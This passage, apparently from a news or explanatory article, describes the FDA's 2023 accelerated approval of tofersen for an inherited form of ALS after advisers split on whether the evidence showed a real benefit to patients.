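American regulators faced a similar choice in 2023 with tofersen, a drug for a rare inherited form of ALS, a fatal nerve disease. In a 28-week trial, the drug lowered blood levels of a protein released by damaged nerve cells, but did not clearly slow patients' decline. The Food and Drug Administration asked nine advisers to judge the evidence by two standards. All nine agreed that the fall in the protein was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Only three found the evidence of a benefit convincing, while five did not and one abstained. The agency approved the drug the next month under the weaker standard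 and required its maker to confirm the benefit in another trial.
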